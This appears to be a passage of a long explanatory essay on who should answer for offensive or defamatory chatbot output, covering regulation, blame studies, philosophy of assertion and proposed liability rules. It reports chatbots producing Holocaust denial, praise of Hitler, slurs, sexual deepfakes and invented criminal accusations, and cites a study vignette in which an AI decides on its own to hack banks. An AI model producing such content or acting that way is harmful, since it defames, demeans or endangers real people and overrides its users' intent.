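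Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, and such pictures may not all count as intimate. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

Enforcement will be difficult. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. That is weak evidence that the ban has failed, but many of these sites have little to lose by ignoring a European regulator. The Commission has therefore also questioned the services through which people find them, including Apple's and Google's app stores.

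Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another law, because vigorous enforcement of the Digital Services Act might have dealt with Grok. Enforcing the act would not have dealt with small sites, though, since its duty to assess systemic risks applies only to the largest services. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, argues that removing an image after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

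### Privacy law

Privacy regulators can also act against some offensive output, because a photo or a claim about a named person is personal data. Ireland and Britain opened privacy investigations into Grok's images in February 2026. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generator had broken Canadian law.

EU privacy law also requires personal data to be accurate. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also included true details about his family. Unlike a defamation claim, such a complaint does not require anyone else to have seen the accusation. But privacy law offers little help when a chatbot insults a group without naming anyone, as Lee Luda did.

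### Which laws cover hateful text

| Measure | Hateful text | Sexual images | Children's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | If illegal, or part of a systemic risk | Yes | Yes |
| EU ban on undressing tools | No | Yes | Sexual images only |
| French criminal law | Some, including Holocaust denial | Yes | Yes |
| British online safety law | If criminal; more on services children use | Yes | Yes |
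| Australian online safety law | Serious abuse aimed at one person | Yes | Yes |
| American laws discussed below | No | Yes | Yes |

Britain's statute of April 2026 on chatbots would cover some hateful text, because stirring up racial hatred is a crime. The threshold for religion is higher. In England and Wales, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred, so Zo's remark about the Quran would fall well short. Under the Online Safety Act, a service assessing the intent behind content generated by a bot has to consider the state of mind of the person who controls the bot, or who can be assumed to control it. On services that children use, the act also covers abuse about race or religion that would be lawful between adults. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

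Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can order a service to remove an intimate image within 24 hours, even if the image is fake. It can act on abusive text only if the text appears intended to cause serious harm to a particular adult. This test excludes most attacks on groups and is hard to apply to an unprompted insult from a chatbot. Since March 2026, industry codes have required companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to keep sexual content and encouragement of self-harm away from children.

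American states have focused on children, suicide and sexual images. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take steps to keep sexually explicit images from reaching them. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York has a similar law on suicide and reminders that also covers adults. xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on undressing technology. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

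None of these American laws would have applied to Grok's praise of Hitler, and few laws that did would be likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. But the American objection to European enforcement doesn't extend to all regulation of content, since the federal government itself regulates sexual deepfakes.

China has the most direct rules on hateful output. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been responsible for its output as if they had produced it themselves, and the rules forbid them to generate content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination. The same article of the rules forbids content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. A company must therefore stop its chatbot from insulting ethnic minorities and also from producing a good deal of criticism of the government.

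## Studies of whom people blame

Some researchers study whom people blame when a chatbot abuses someone by reading what was written about a real failure, usually Tay's. Others ask participants to judge a short invented case, then change one detail to see whether the blame shifts.

### Reactions to Tay

For *Talking to Bots* (2016), Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions and personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared notes to find each other's blind spots.

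The study found two main themes in how users saw Tay. Some saw it as a victim, a naive program that people had corrupted. One wrote that a child raised by a village like Twitter turns out a "vulgar, racist, junkie troll", and another asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay had only "held up a mirror". Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the machines in the *Terminator* films.

Neither theme includes much blame for Microsoft. But the researchers looked for tweets about Tay's behavior and personality, so a tweet that criticised only Microsoft's managers was less likely to be in the sample. They also gave no count for either theme, so the study cannot show which view was more common.

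Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, analysed 56 stories about Tay from 13 online newspapers in Spanish and English. Three coders sorted the stories by main angle, such as conflict, human interest or responsibility, and recorded whom each story held responsible and whom it presented as harmed. The coders' agreement was high, at 0.91.

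Twitter users were the culprits in 40% of the stories (about 22) and Microsoft in 17% (about 10). A third of the stories presented Tay itself as the victim, sometimes as a "baby robot". Only 12% (about seven) presented women or the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted as victims.

Many reporters seem to have adopted Microsoft's explanation that a coordinated attack was to blame. The sample may exaggerate how many did, because the paper dates its start to April, a week after Tay's release, when that explanation was already widely known.

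Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues think the newspapers were wrong. They think users shared responsibility for what happened, but only Microsoft was accountable for Tay's words, because its designers should have foreseen the harm. The counts cannot support or refute that conclusion.

### When a machine does the same wrong as a person

In an experiment, researchers can hold the wrong constant and change who commits it. The usual measure of the difference is Cohen's d:

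d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies about hiring. In most of them, participants read that a technology company hired almost no women because female applicants had received low ratings, which came from a human recruiter for some participants and from an algorithm for others. The table gives five of the results, with the number of participants left after excluding those who failed attention checks.

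| Comparison | Participants | Average ratings | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at a human or an algorithm | 770 | 73.4 and 61.1 out of 100 | 0.42 |
| The same, among Norwegian technology workers | 155 | 6.60 and 6.16 out of 7 | 0.34 |
| Outrage at an algorithm from a sexist or an egalitarian company | 783 in four groups | 5.83 and 4.96 out of 7 | 0.79 |
| Outrage at an algorithm described as humanlike or as a tool | 737 | 51.8 and 52.1 out of 100 | No significant difference |
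| Company's liability for a human or an algorithm | 225, all men | 66.6 and 49.1 out of 100 | 0.61 |

People were less outraged at the algorithm than at a human recruiter, apparently because they thought it less prejudiced. The comparison between software companies supports this explanation. When participants learned that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, they were as outraged at it as at the human recruiter.

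The main effect is modest. A d of 0.42 means that a random participant who read about the human would be more outraged than one who read about the algorithm about 62% of the time. The effect was not significant in the first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited several hundred more, which they disclosed. Five further experiments found the same effect, with d between 0.26 and 0.80.

Lower outrage at the discrimination did not clearly protect the company. In another study, with 458 participants, Bigman and colleagues measured anger at the company before and after revealing the discrimination. Before, people were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human. Afterwards, they were about equally angry at both (64.5 for the company with the algorithm and 60.2 for the one with the human, a difference that could be chance).

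Other experiments found the opposite. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, reported four studies with 1,252 participants in which people attributed more sexism to the algorithm. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the conflict. The later result comes from a conference poster whose abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to weigh against eight fully reported studies.

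*The AI Double Standard* (2024) also found that participants judged a chatbot assistant more severely than a human one after reading that it had behaved immorally. Reading about a bad chatbot lowered their opinion of chatbot assistants in general, just as reading about a bad human assistant lowered their opinion of human assistants. A scandal at one operator could therefore damage a competitor's reputation.

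One possible reason for the disagreement is that a star rating contains no words. People can easily believe that a rating algorithm is only following its data, but a slur sounds hostile whoever produces it. None of these studies compared a slur from a person with the same slur from a chatbot.

*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven events from the news, including an AI beauty contest judge that chose mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read a version with the moral violation and others read a version without it. The violation made people see the AI as more in the wrong, but not the organisation, the programmer or the users. Only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred.

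### How humanlike the chatbot seems

Microsoft gave Tay an age and a personality, and Scatter Lab did the same for Luda. If people blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind, that design choice could lead them to blame the company less.

People do not attribute much of a mind to AI in general. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues (2025) had 975 participants rate 26 entities. The participants placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in their ability to plan and act. Their ratings of the systems' moral responsibility were higher and more varied. The highest-rated AI, a self-driving Tesla, was rated about as morally responsible as a chimpanzee.

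In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo ran three studies to test whether people blame an AI more when they perceive it as having more of a mind. In the first, 180 people each read three cases based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility, in percentages, among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point they gave the AI on a seven-point scale of perceived mind, people assigned it about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

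That is only a correlation, so Joo next varied how the AI was described. The 163 participants read about an AI that put important people first in the queue for Covid-19 vaccines or censored news. For some it was a nameless program, while for others it had a name (Tay, in the vaccine story), hobbies and a favourite film. The humanlike version received 0.66 points more blame on a seven-point scale, a small effect. This time participants rated each party separately, and they did not blame the company any less.

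In the third study, participants again divided 100% of the blame, and the company's share fell again. Much of this drop may be arithmetic, since a larger share for the AI has to reduce someone else's. The evidence is also weak. With 101 participants, the effects were small (d of 0.35 for the AI and 0.34 for the company), and they were significant only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In every study, the AI still received less blame than the company.

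Bigman and colleagues found that participants thought a humanlike algorithm was more prejudiced but were no more outraged by it. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more. A company therefore cannot rely on giving its chatbot a personality to avoid blame.

### Who chose the harmful act

Companies often say that users provoked their chatbots. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story about bank hacking to test how much this changes people's judgments. About 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions, then rated how much the AI and the user were to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. The effect size is the average gap between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps.

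| Version | AI's blame | User's blame | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack banks | 47.4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack banks | 73.7 | 49.7 | 0.48 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack banks | 73.2 | 49.4 | 0.44 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the harmful act. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. If the pattern holds for speech, people would mostly blame the user who dictated a sentence for Tay to repeat, but the chatbot for Zo's answer to a question about healthcare. Even in the clearest case of misuse, participants still assigned some blame to the AI.

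Many real exchanges fall between these versions, but Carro and Lagnado did not test a user who only hints at something offensive. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users were the main source of toxicity in the chats it examined, but that models also tended to give toxic replies when a prompt only hinted at something toxic. The leading questions people put to Grok in July 2025 invited offensive answers without dictating them.

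Study participants saw a person as more of a cause than an AI that made the same decision. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) offers a likely reason. In written explanations, its participants often described AIs as programmed and therefore as not intending the result.

### Views on the company's share

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the hacking story. Participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. They rated each party on a separate scale, so a higher rating for the developer did not require a lower one for the user. News reports may therefore lead readers to blame users more if they describe only what users typed and leave out the company's instructions to the model.

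*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found a related pattern in judgments of a hiring system. Participants who mentioned the developer or the user when explaining their answers blamed the system less, though this accounted for only about 4% of the variation in blame. The causation may also run the other way, because someone who already thinks it silly to blame software will naturally mention the people behind it.

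Bigman and colleagues also asked directly about legal liability, which is distinct from blame. Participants read that rejected applicants were suing the company, and they considered it less liable when an algorithm had done the rating. But the researchers had told them that the claim required proof of intentional prejudice. Anyone who thinks an algorithm has no intentions would find for the company under that test, even if they wanted it to pay compensation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge claims based on carelessness, such as Wolf River's against Google.

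Questions about responsibility can also group together parties that a court would separate. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a case in which a small restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, with life-threatening results. Participants rank the responsibility of the user, the AI system and "the AI system's developer or deployer". Someone who ranks the last of these highest could be blaming either the restaurant or the firm that built the model. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, however, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company.

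### Invented cases and real abuse

Carro and Lagnado told participants what each party had done. That makes the comparison cleaner, but after a real incident people usually see only the chatbot's words and have to guess the rest. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which studied manipulative replies, were less certain. One said, "I don't know who to blame - it just feels wrong". A few blamed nobody, and others hesitated because the company might not have intended the behavior.

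People given the same conversation can also blame different parties. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants blamed the programmer, while others thought the person in the scenario should have written a better prompt or stopped arguing with a machine. Experienced users were especially likely to criticise the prompt. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found similar disagreement among people who use chatbots for role-play. An average blame score can hide such splits, since a group divided evenly between 0 and 100 has the same average as one where everyone answers 50.

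Most of the experiments also questioned bystanders rather than targets. Bigman and colleagues limited their liability study to men, who were not the targets of the discrimination. In a larger British sample, men were clearly less outraged at sexism from an algorithm than from a person, while for women the difference was much smaller and might have been chance. The people a chatbot insults may therefore make less allowance than bystanders for its being a machine. The game designer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay insulted, criticised both the users who had ruined it within hours and the designers who had not asked how someone could use it to hurt people.

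## Arguments about who should answer for generated speech

Who deserves the blame for a chatbot's reply depends partly on whether the reply is a statement. If it is, someone must have made it, but if it only resembles one, the question is who should answer for showing it to people.

### Whether a chatbot says anything

In philosophy, an assertion is a statement that a speaker puts forward as true, and making one creates obligations. In an example from Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays has an obligation to you to be right.

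Grok wrote in a French reply that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfecting against typhus. The sentence has the form of an assertion, but Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that a chatbot cannot make one. In their view, only a speaker whom others can sanction can assert anything, and a sanction works only if losing credibility is bad for the speaker. A historian who wrote that sentence would be punished by the loss of their reputation, whereas a chatbot has no interests, so people can stop trusting it but can't punish it. On this view, Grok asserted nothing about Auschwitz.

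Other philosophers think that a person or company speaks through the chatbot. Löhr quotes Green and Michel, who hold that such systems perform "proxy speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them", and Nickel, who calls it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for an assertion. On this view, the Auschwitz reply would be an assertion by xAI or its engineers. The company is the better candidate because it ran the account and later used it to post corrections. An engineer who had improved Grok's French, for example, would not have made a claim about gas chambers. But a company normally decides what its spokesperson will say, and nobody at xAI is known to have chosen this claim.

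Löhr thinks the proxy view fails for chatbots that keep learning from their owners. A future home assistant might wrongly tell its owner that the sun is shining. If Amazon had sold it with a warning that it would need time to learn, Löhr thinks a complaint to Amazon would be misplaced. But the assistant can't owe anyone an apology either. Löhr would rather extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots than conclude that they do not speak at all.

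This would do little for people hurt by the Auschwitz reply, because Grok has no money to pay them and nothing to lose. Löhr also makes an exception that covers this case, holding companies responsible for racist and sexist replies because they control the repair.

A third group of views treats the output as speech-like but without a speaker. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes talking to a chatbot as make-believe, in which the replies are literally meaningless but have meaning within the game. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* similarly argues that models lack the intentions that give words meaning, though it accepts that people can still learn true things from the output. On these views, Grok's reply was a string of words that readers interpreted as a claim about history. However, people who play a game usually know that they are playing, so make-believe is an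 odd description of readers who believed the reply.

Lawyers can sometimes avoid the dispute. Figueroa (2026), in *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, follows earlier scholars in arguing that the first legal question about free speech is whether there is speech, not whether there is a speaker. A court can also treat a company as the publisher of a sentence without deciding whether the chatbot meant anything by it. xAI therefore has no excuse under any of the three views, because it put the reply on a public network whether or not the reply was an assertion.

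*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a rule for the chatbot's design instead. On matters that affect public debate or people's basic interests, an AI system would have to answer "Undetermined" unless it could support its assertion or denial with grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. The rule would have blocked the Auschwitz claim, for which no such grounds exist. But a system that failed to assemble the evidence might also answer "Undetermined" when asked whether the Holocaust happened, which would itself be offensive. The rule also wouldn't prevent slurs, which need not claim anything.

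### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in 2004 with the example of an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own program while in use. Applied to a chatbot, the argument runs as follows:

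1. A person deserves blame for an event only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The developer can neither control nor foresee the particular sentence that a model generates.
3. In some cases, nobody else can either. The user who asked Zo about healthcare could not have expected a remark about the Quran.
4. In those cases, nobody deserves blame for the sentence.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion but see no problem in it. Löhr cites Tigard, and Köhler and colleagues, who regard many supposed gaps as ordinary accidents for which people should not expect to find a culprit. That attitude may be right for a late elevator, but it is harder to accept when a student receives a message telling them to die, because they will reasonably want someone to explain it and apologise.

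The comparison with Matthias's elevator is also limited, because the elevator changed after the manufacturer sold it, while many chatbots run on a model that stays the same between updates. Their replies are hard to predict because users can type anything and the model generates text partly at random. But the developer can test the same model the public will use, thousands of times if necessary.

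The second premise is true of a particular sentence, but blame may not require anyone to foresee the exact words. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that it is enough if people's decisions made a category of output a foreseeable risk. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. If an ordinary die did damage whenever the same number came up five times in a row, the chance of damage in five rolls would be 1 in 1,296, so the manufacturer couldn't say who would be harmed. But if a million people each rolled one five times, about 770 would get such a run, and the manufacturer could work that out before selling any.

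Developers foresee offensive output as a category. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that an early version of GPT-4 could generate hate speech and "harassing, demeaning, and hateful content". *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes this passage. Volokh found no mention of libel, defamation or reputation in OpenAI's 100-page document.

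Foresight alone does not establish blame, though. Car manufacturers know that people will die in their cars, and most people blame them only if they neglected a reasonable precaution. Hilbert deals with this by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That is a good test, but people would then dispute how much abuse is acceptable and how many harmless replies a company should block to prevent it. Hilbert also stresses that people make deliberate choices at every stage, from setting the model's training objective to monitoring the model after release. This shows that people contributed to the output, but not that any of them acted wrongly.

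The argument for a responsibility gap also applies only to the moment when the model generates the sentence. Once Grok's Auschwitz reply was online, nobody at xAI had to predict it. They could read it, and the company could have deleted it. Leaving it up would not be excused even if nobody was to blame for the sentence at first.

Another reply to Matthias is that a company chooses to run a risk and profits from it, so it should pay for any resulting harm, even if no one is at fault. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that the law normally traces harm caused by objects back to people, and that owners of some animals are liable without fault. A zoo that keeps a tiger carefully may still have to pay if the tiger escapes.

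Matthias could accept all of this, because a duty to pay is different from blame. Löhr notes that if a new law fills the gap by making someone accountable, the gap must have existed. Compensation without blame may also leave victims dissatisfied. Hilbert suggests the American vaccine injury fund, financed by a tax on each dose, as one model for AI. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay people defamed by chatbots, but nobody would have to admit that those people had been wronged.

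### What a claimant would have to prove

Legal scholars have proposed several rules for deciding who should pay. They differ mainly in what they require from the person who sues.

| Rule | What the claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Notice and correction | The company learned of a specific false claim and did not take reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from repeating it |
| Negligent design | A reasonable precaution would have reduced the risk, and its absence caused the harm |
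| The chatbot as the company's agent | The company would be liable if a person working for it had written the same thing |
| Strict liability | The product caused a harm that the law recognises, usually through a defect, even if the company was careful |
| Liability of the user | The user elicited the text or passed it on, with whatever fault the law requires |

Most of these rules adapt existing law. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that they should, because statutes written for one technology quickly become outdated and large companies influence their content. But courts still have to decide how the old rules apply.

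Suppose a user goads a chatbot, in a private chat, into calling a neighbour by an ethnic slur, and the chatbot also falsely writes that the neighbour steals from shops. The user then posts a screenshot under the neighbour's name. The example includes the false accusation because the slur alone would not support an American defamation claim.

### Notice and correction

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh argues that a company that ignores notice of a particular falsehood may meet the actual malice standard that applies to public figures. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh explains that a company could comply by keeping a table of claims that people have shown to be false and checking each reply against it before the user sees it. The filter would block some harmless replies and miss some reworded accusations,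 but the law would require only reasonable steps.

The proposal is similar to the rule for bookshops, which can be liable for a defamatory book once someone tells them what is in it. Volokh would not make a company investigate every complaint. If a credible newspaper made the accusation and the person accused disputes it, the company could leave the answer unchanged. If the chatbot has invented a quotation, the company has little excuse for leaving it.

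The neighbour could send the company the screenshot and ask it to block the accusation of theft. That would protect against later replies but would not compensate the neighbour for the first one. Volokh does not expect that filters will have to stop people who deliberately evade them, since those people will probably know that the result is unreliable. That reasoning fails here, because the user wants to humiliate the neighbour and the people who see the post do not know how the user obtained the chatbot's reply.

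The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, would let a company keep its immunity under Section 230 unless the claimant showed, among other things, concrete injury to reputation or finances and unreasonable inaction by the company after notice. Someone a chatbot had accused would probably get nothing unless the company let the accusation reappear after being notified.

### Negligent design

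Liability that depends on an earlier complaint doesn't help someone harmed by a chatbot's first false statement. In *Bots Behaving Badly*, Brown turns to product liability because defamation law depends on a state of mind that neither a chatbot nor its developer is likely to have had. Brown would treat a model as defective if its design made defamatory statements likely. Evidence of a defect could include training data full of falsehoods, a preference for sensational over accurate material, or a failure to test.

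Volokh suggests more specific precautions. A developer could have the program check that any quotation exists, or stop it from using quotation marks for real people's words. The program could also recheck any accusation before displaying it. When Volokh asked GPT-4 for law professors who had been convicted of crimes, its answer named one who had supposedly faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, its reply withdrew the claim and apologised. Most users would not ask twice, so an automatic second check might have prevented the error.

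Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, oppose both broad immunity and broad liability because either could encourage the wrong designs. A developer with complete immunity has little legal reason to improve its model. If the law protected only systems that quote their sources word for word, developers might choose that design even where it repeats other people's abuse. They also report that ChatGPT falsely claimed that Lemley had misappropriated trade secrets, perhaps because he writes about trade secret law.

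It is uncertain whether American courts would allow claimants to avoid the usual questions about intent in this way. Margot Kaminski, reviewing Brown's article for the legal scholarship website Jotwell, points to a 2023 Supreme Court decision that required proof of a speaker's state of mind before a threat could lose its protection. Kaminski thinks the ruling leaves some room for Brown's approach but regrets that Brown did not discuss the decision.

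The result for the neighbour would depend on how hard the user had to work. If a single plain request was enough, the neighbour could argue that the company had neglected an obvious safeguard. If the user spent an hour finding a jailbreak, the company could reply that its safeguards were reasonable. Either way, the neighbour would need technical evidence, most of which belongs to the company. Hilbert therefore suggests presuming that the system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care.

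John Goldberg, also writing for Jotwell, contrasts two people. One lost a job because an employer's AI search invented an accusation. The other knows only that a chatbot will produce such an accusation when asked, and may be unable to show that anyone important ever saw it. When the user posts the screenshot, the neighbour can point to the people who saw it, but the company will answer that the user, not the chatbot, showed it to them.

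### The chatbot as the company's agent

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue for a simpler test, in which the law treats an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so it should not escape liability by using a machine. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI even where the AI did the job worse. This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can assert anything.

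Writing after the Munich ruling against Google, they mention another false accusation, in which Google's AI summary called the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac a sex offender. MacIsaac is suing in Ontario. They also estimate that Google displays 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This estimate assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number must be lower.

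The analogy with employees is less helpful when liability depends on what the speaker knew. An employer can be liable for a lie because its employee knew the truth, but a chatbot has no comparable knowledge to attribute to the company. Courts could instead ask whether a careful person with the same information would have written the reply, though Schneier and Sanders do not discuss this. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law, analyses customer-service chatbots using agency law's rules on when a customer may rely on an agent's promises. Those rules are of little use to a neighbour who was never a customer.

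Under this test, the neighbour would ask whether the company would be liable if an employee had written the reply after the user's goading. The company might be liable for the false accusation of theft if answering users was the employee's job. In the United States it would probably not be liable for the slur, because the employee could lawfully have written it. Hilbert also notes that it is unclear how agency law would apply to a separate developer that trained the model, whose choices may have mattered more than the operator's.

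### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer may have to pay damages even if it took all due care, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. This rule is the easiest for claimants because they don't have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. It also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require.

The neighbour could then recover for the accusation of theft even if the user had defeated excellent safeguards. That seems harsh on the company, though a court could reduce its share of the liability because of what the user did. Strict liability would not help with the slur, because it removes only the need to prove fault, and the words would still be lawful. American constitutional law also limits the rule. Volokh explains that claims over speech on matters of public concern require at least negligence.

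Critics also fear the total cost of liability. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* warns that treating developers as publishers of everything their models generate could destroy the technology. Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses might become unprofitable, but see no duty to accommodate a system that nobody can trust. Their answer is convincing for an AI doctor that often gives dangerous advice, but less so for a general chatbot that is useful to millions of people and defames a few. A fund or insurance might compensate the people it defames without ending the service.

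### The user who elicits or republishes

The Dallas Bar Association (2026) expects that future claimants may sue the person who wrote the prompt or republished the output. Courts have long dealt with people who pass on doubtful accusations, so a suit over republication fits existing law better than one against a developer. Tenzer, in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also sees people who republish false output as one reason claimants can still succeed.

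In this example the user is the obvious defendant, because they chose the neighbour, provoked the reply and showed it to others. Participants in the blame experiments also tended to blame whoever had chosen the harmful act. The user could not easily claim to have believed an accusation they had spent the conversation trying to obtain. But the user may be anonymous or have no money, and holding users responsible does not help people whom a chatbot insults without provocation.

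Philosophers disagree about whether generated text counts as the user's own speech. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* discusses Sarah Fisher's view that users have too little control over the text to be its sole authors, because the model makes many of the detailed choices. But Fisher thinks users can adopt the text as their own, for example by pasting it into a post. The neighbour's case supports this. The user may not have written the slur, but chose to say it in public by posting the screenshot, unless the post made clear that the screenshot was meant to criticise the chatbot.

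Eliciting a reply should not always count against someone. According to Mind Matters (2025), Google argued that Starbuck had elicited at least some of the statements at issue in that lawsuit. But a person who asks a chatbot about themselves may want to know what it tells others. A court should therefore distinguish a neutral question from an attempt to produce abuse, and ask whether other people would have received the same answer.

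The neighbour can sue both the user and the company. Hilbert proposes dividing responsibility according to how much each party shaped the output and what it should have foreseen. Here, most of the responsibility would fall on the user, but the company would bear a share if a plain request was enough to produce the reply. The company's share would be much larger if the chatbot had posted the reply itself on a public account.

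### Whose freedom of speech

Any of these rules could lead companies to block lawful speech. People often make the mistake of asking whether "AI speech" deserves protection without saying whose right is at stake. The chatbot's own claim is the weakest. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* sets out the argument that rights protect their holder's interests, and that a system without consciousness has no interests to protect. Some philosophers think it is uncertain whether AI systems are conscious, but that uncertainty would not explain why a chatbot would need to use a slur.

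Developers have a better claim to First Amendment protection. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that American law probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, with the same exceptions for defamation. Developers choose what a model should discuss, and the Supreme Court has treated social networks' moderation rules as expressive choices. But not every choice is expressive, and users may see no message in a filter that keeps conversations from becoming too sexual.

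Hilbert cites a further objection by Austin and Levy that words are a person's speech only if the person knew what they were saying. Someone who trains a language model doesn't know what it will tell each user. A developer could answer that a newspaper's owner doesn't read every article either, but there the reporter knows what the article says. Developers also weaken their claim that the output is their speech whenever they call an offensive reply a malfunction. xAI could defend Grok's irreverent style as its own expression, but it would struggle to say the same of a claim about Auschwitz that it later corrected.

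Users have an interest in what they can create. A novelist may want dialogue for a racist character, and a teacher may want examples of propaganda. If developers were strictly liable for every slur, they would probably refuse such requests. The user in the example has a weaker interest, because posting a false accusation against a private person is not protected the way writing fiction is.

**Listeners**, the people who want to read a chatbot's output, can claim a right to receive it even without a human speaker. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law restricting the delivery of communist propaganda from abroad because Americans had a right to receive it, regardless of the foreign authors' rights. The same reasoning would count against a law that stopped chatbots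 from criticising the government or discussing abortion.

But listeners also have an interest in not being misled. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* describes Rubén Marciel's argument that citizens have a right to information because democracy depends on it. This right could justify either leaving chatbots unregulated or restricting false political claims. Listeners' interests therefore provide a much stronger argument against banning an opinion than against requiring a correction when a chatbot invents a crime.

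The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* that AI output can be protected speech and still give rise to legal liability. As in the Garcia case, much depends on whether a claim challenges a product's design or its words. A duty to test for false accusations interferes less with expression than a ban on a political opinion, although both affect what the chatbot writes.

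Slurs are harder to regulate in the United States. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) finds that none of the First Amendment's exceptions fits harmful AI content well. The exception for fighting words, for instance, covers insults likely to provoke immediate violence, which text in a private chat rarely does. The article argues that the doctrine is at fault and has come to protect companies' editorial choices at the expense of democracy. Until courts change the doctrine, the neighbour could win damages for the false accusation of theft but would have to ask the social network to remove the slur.
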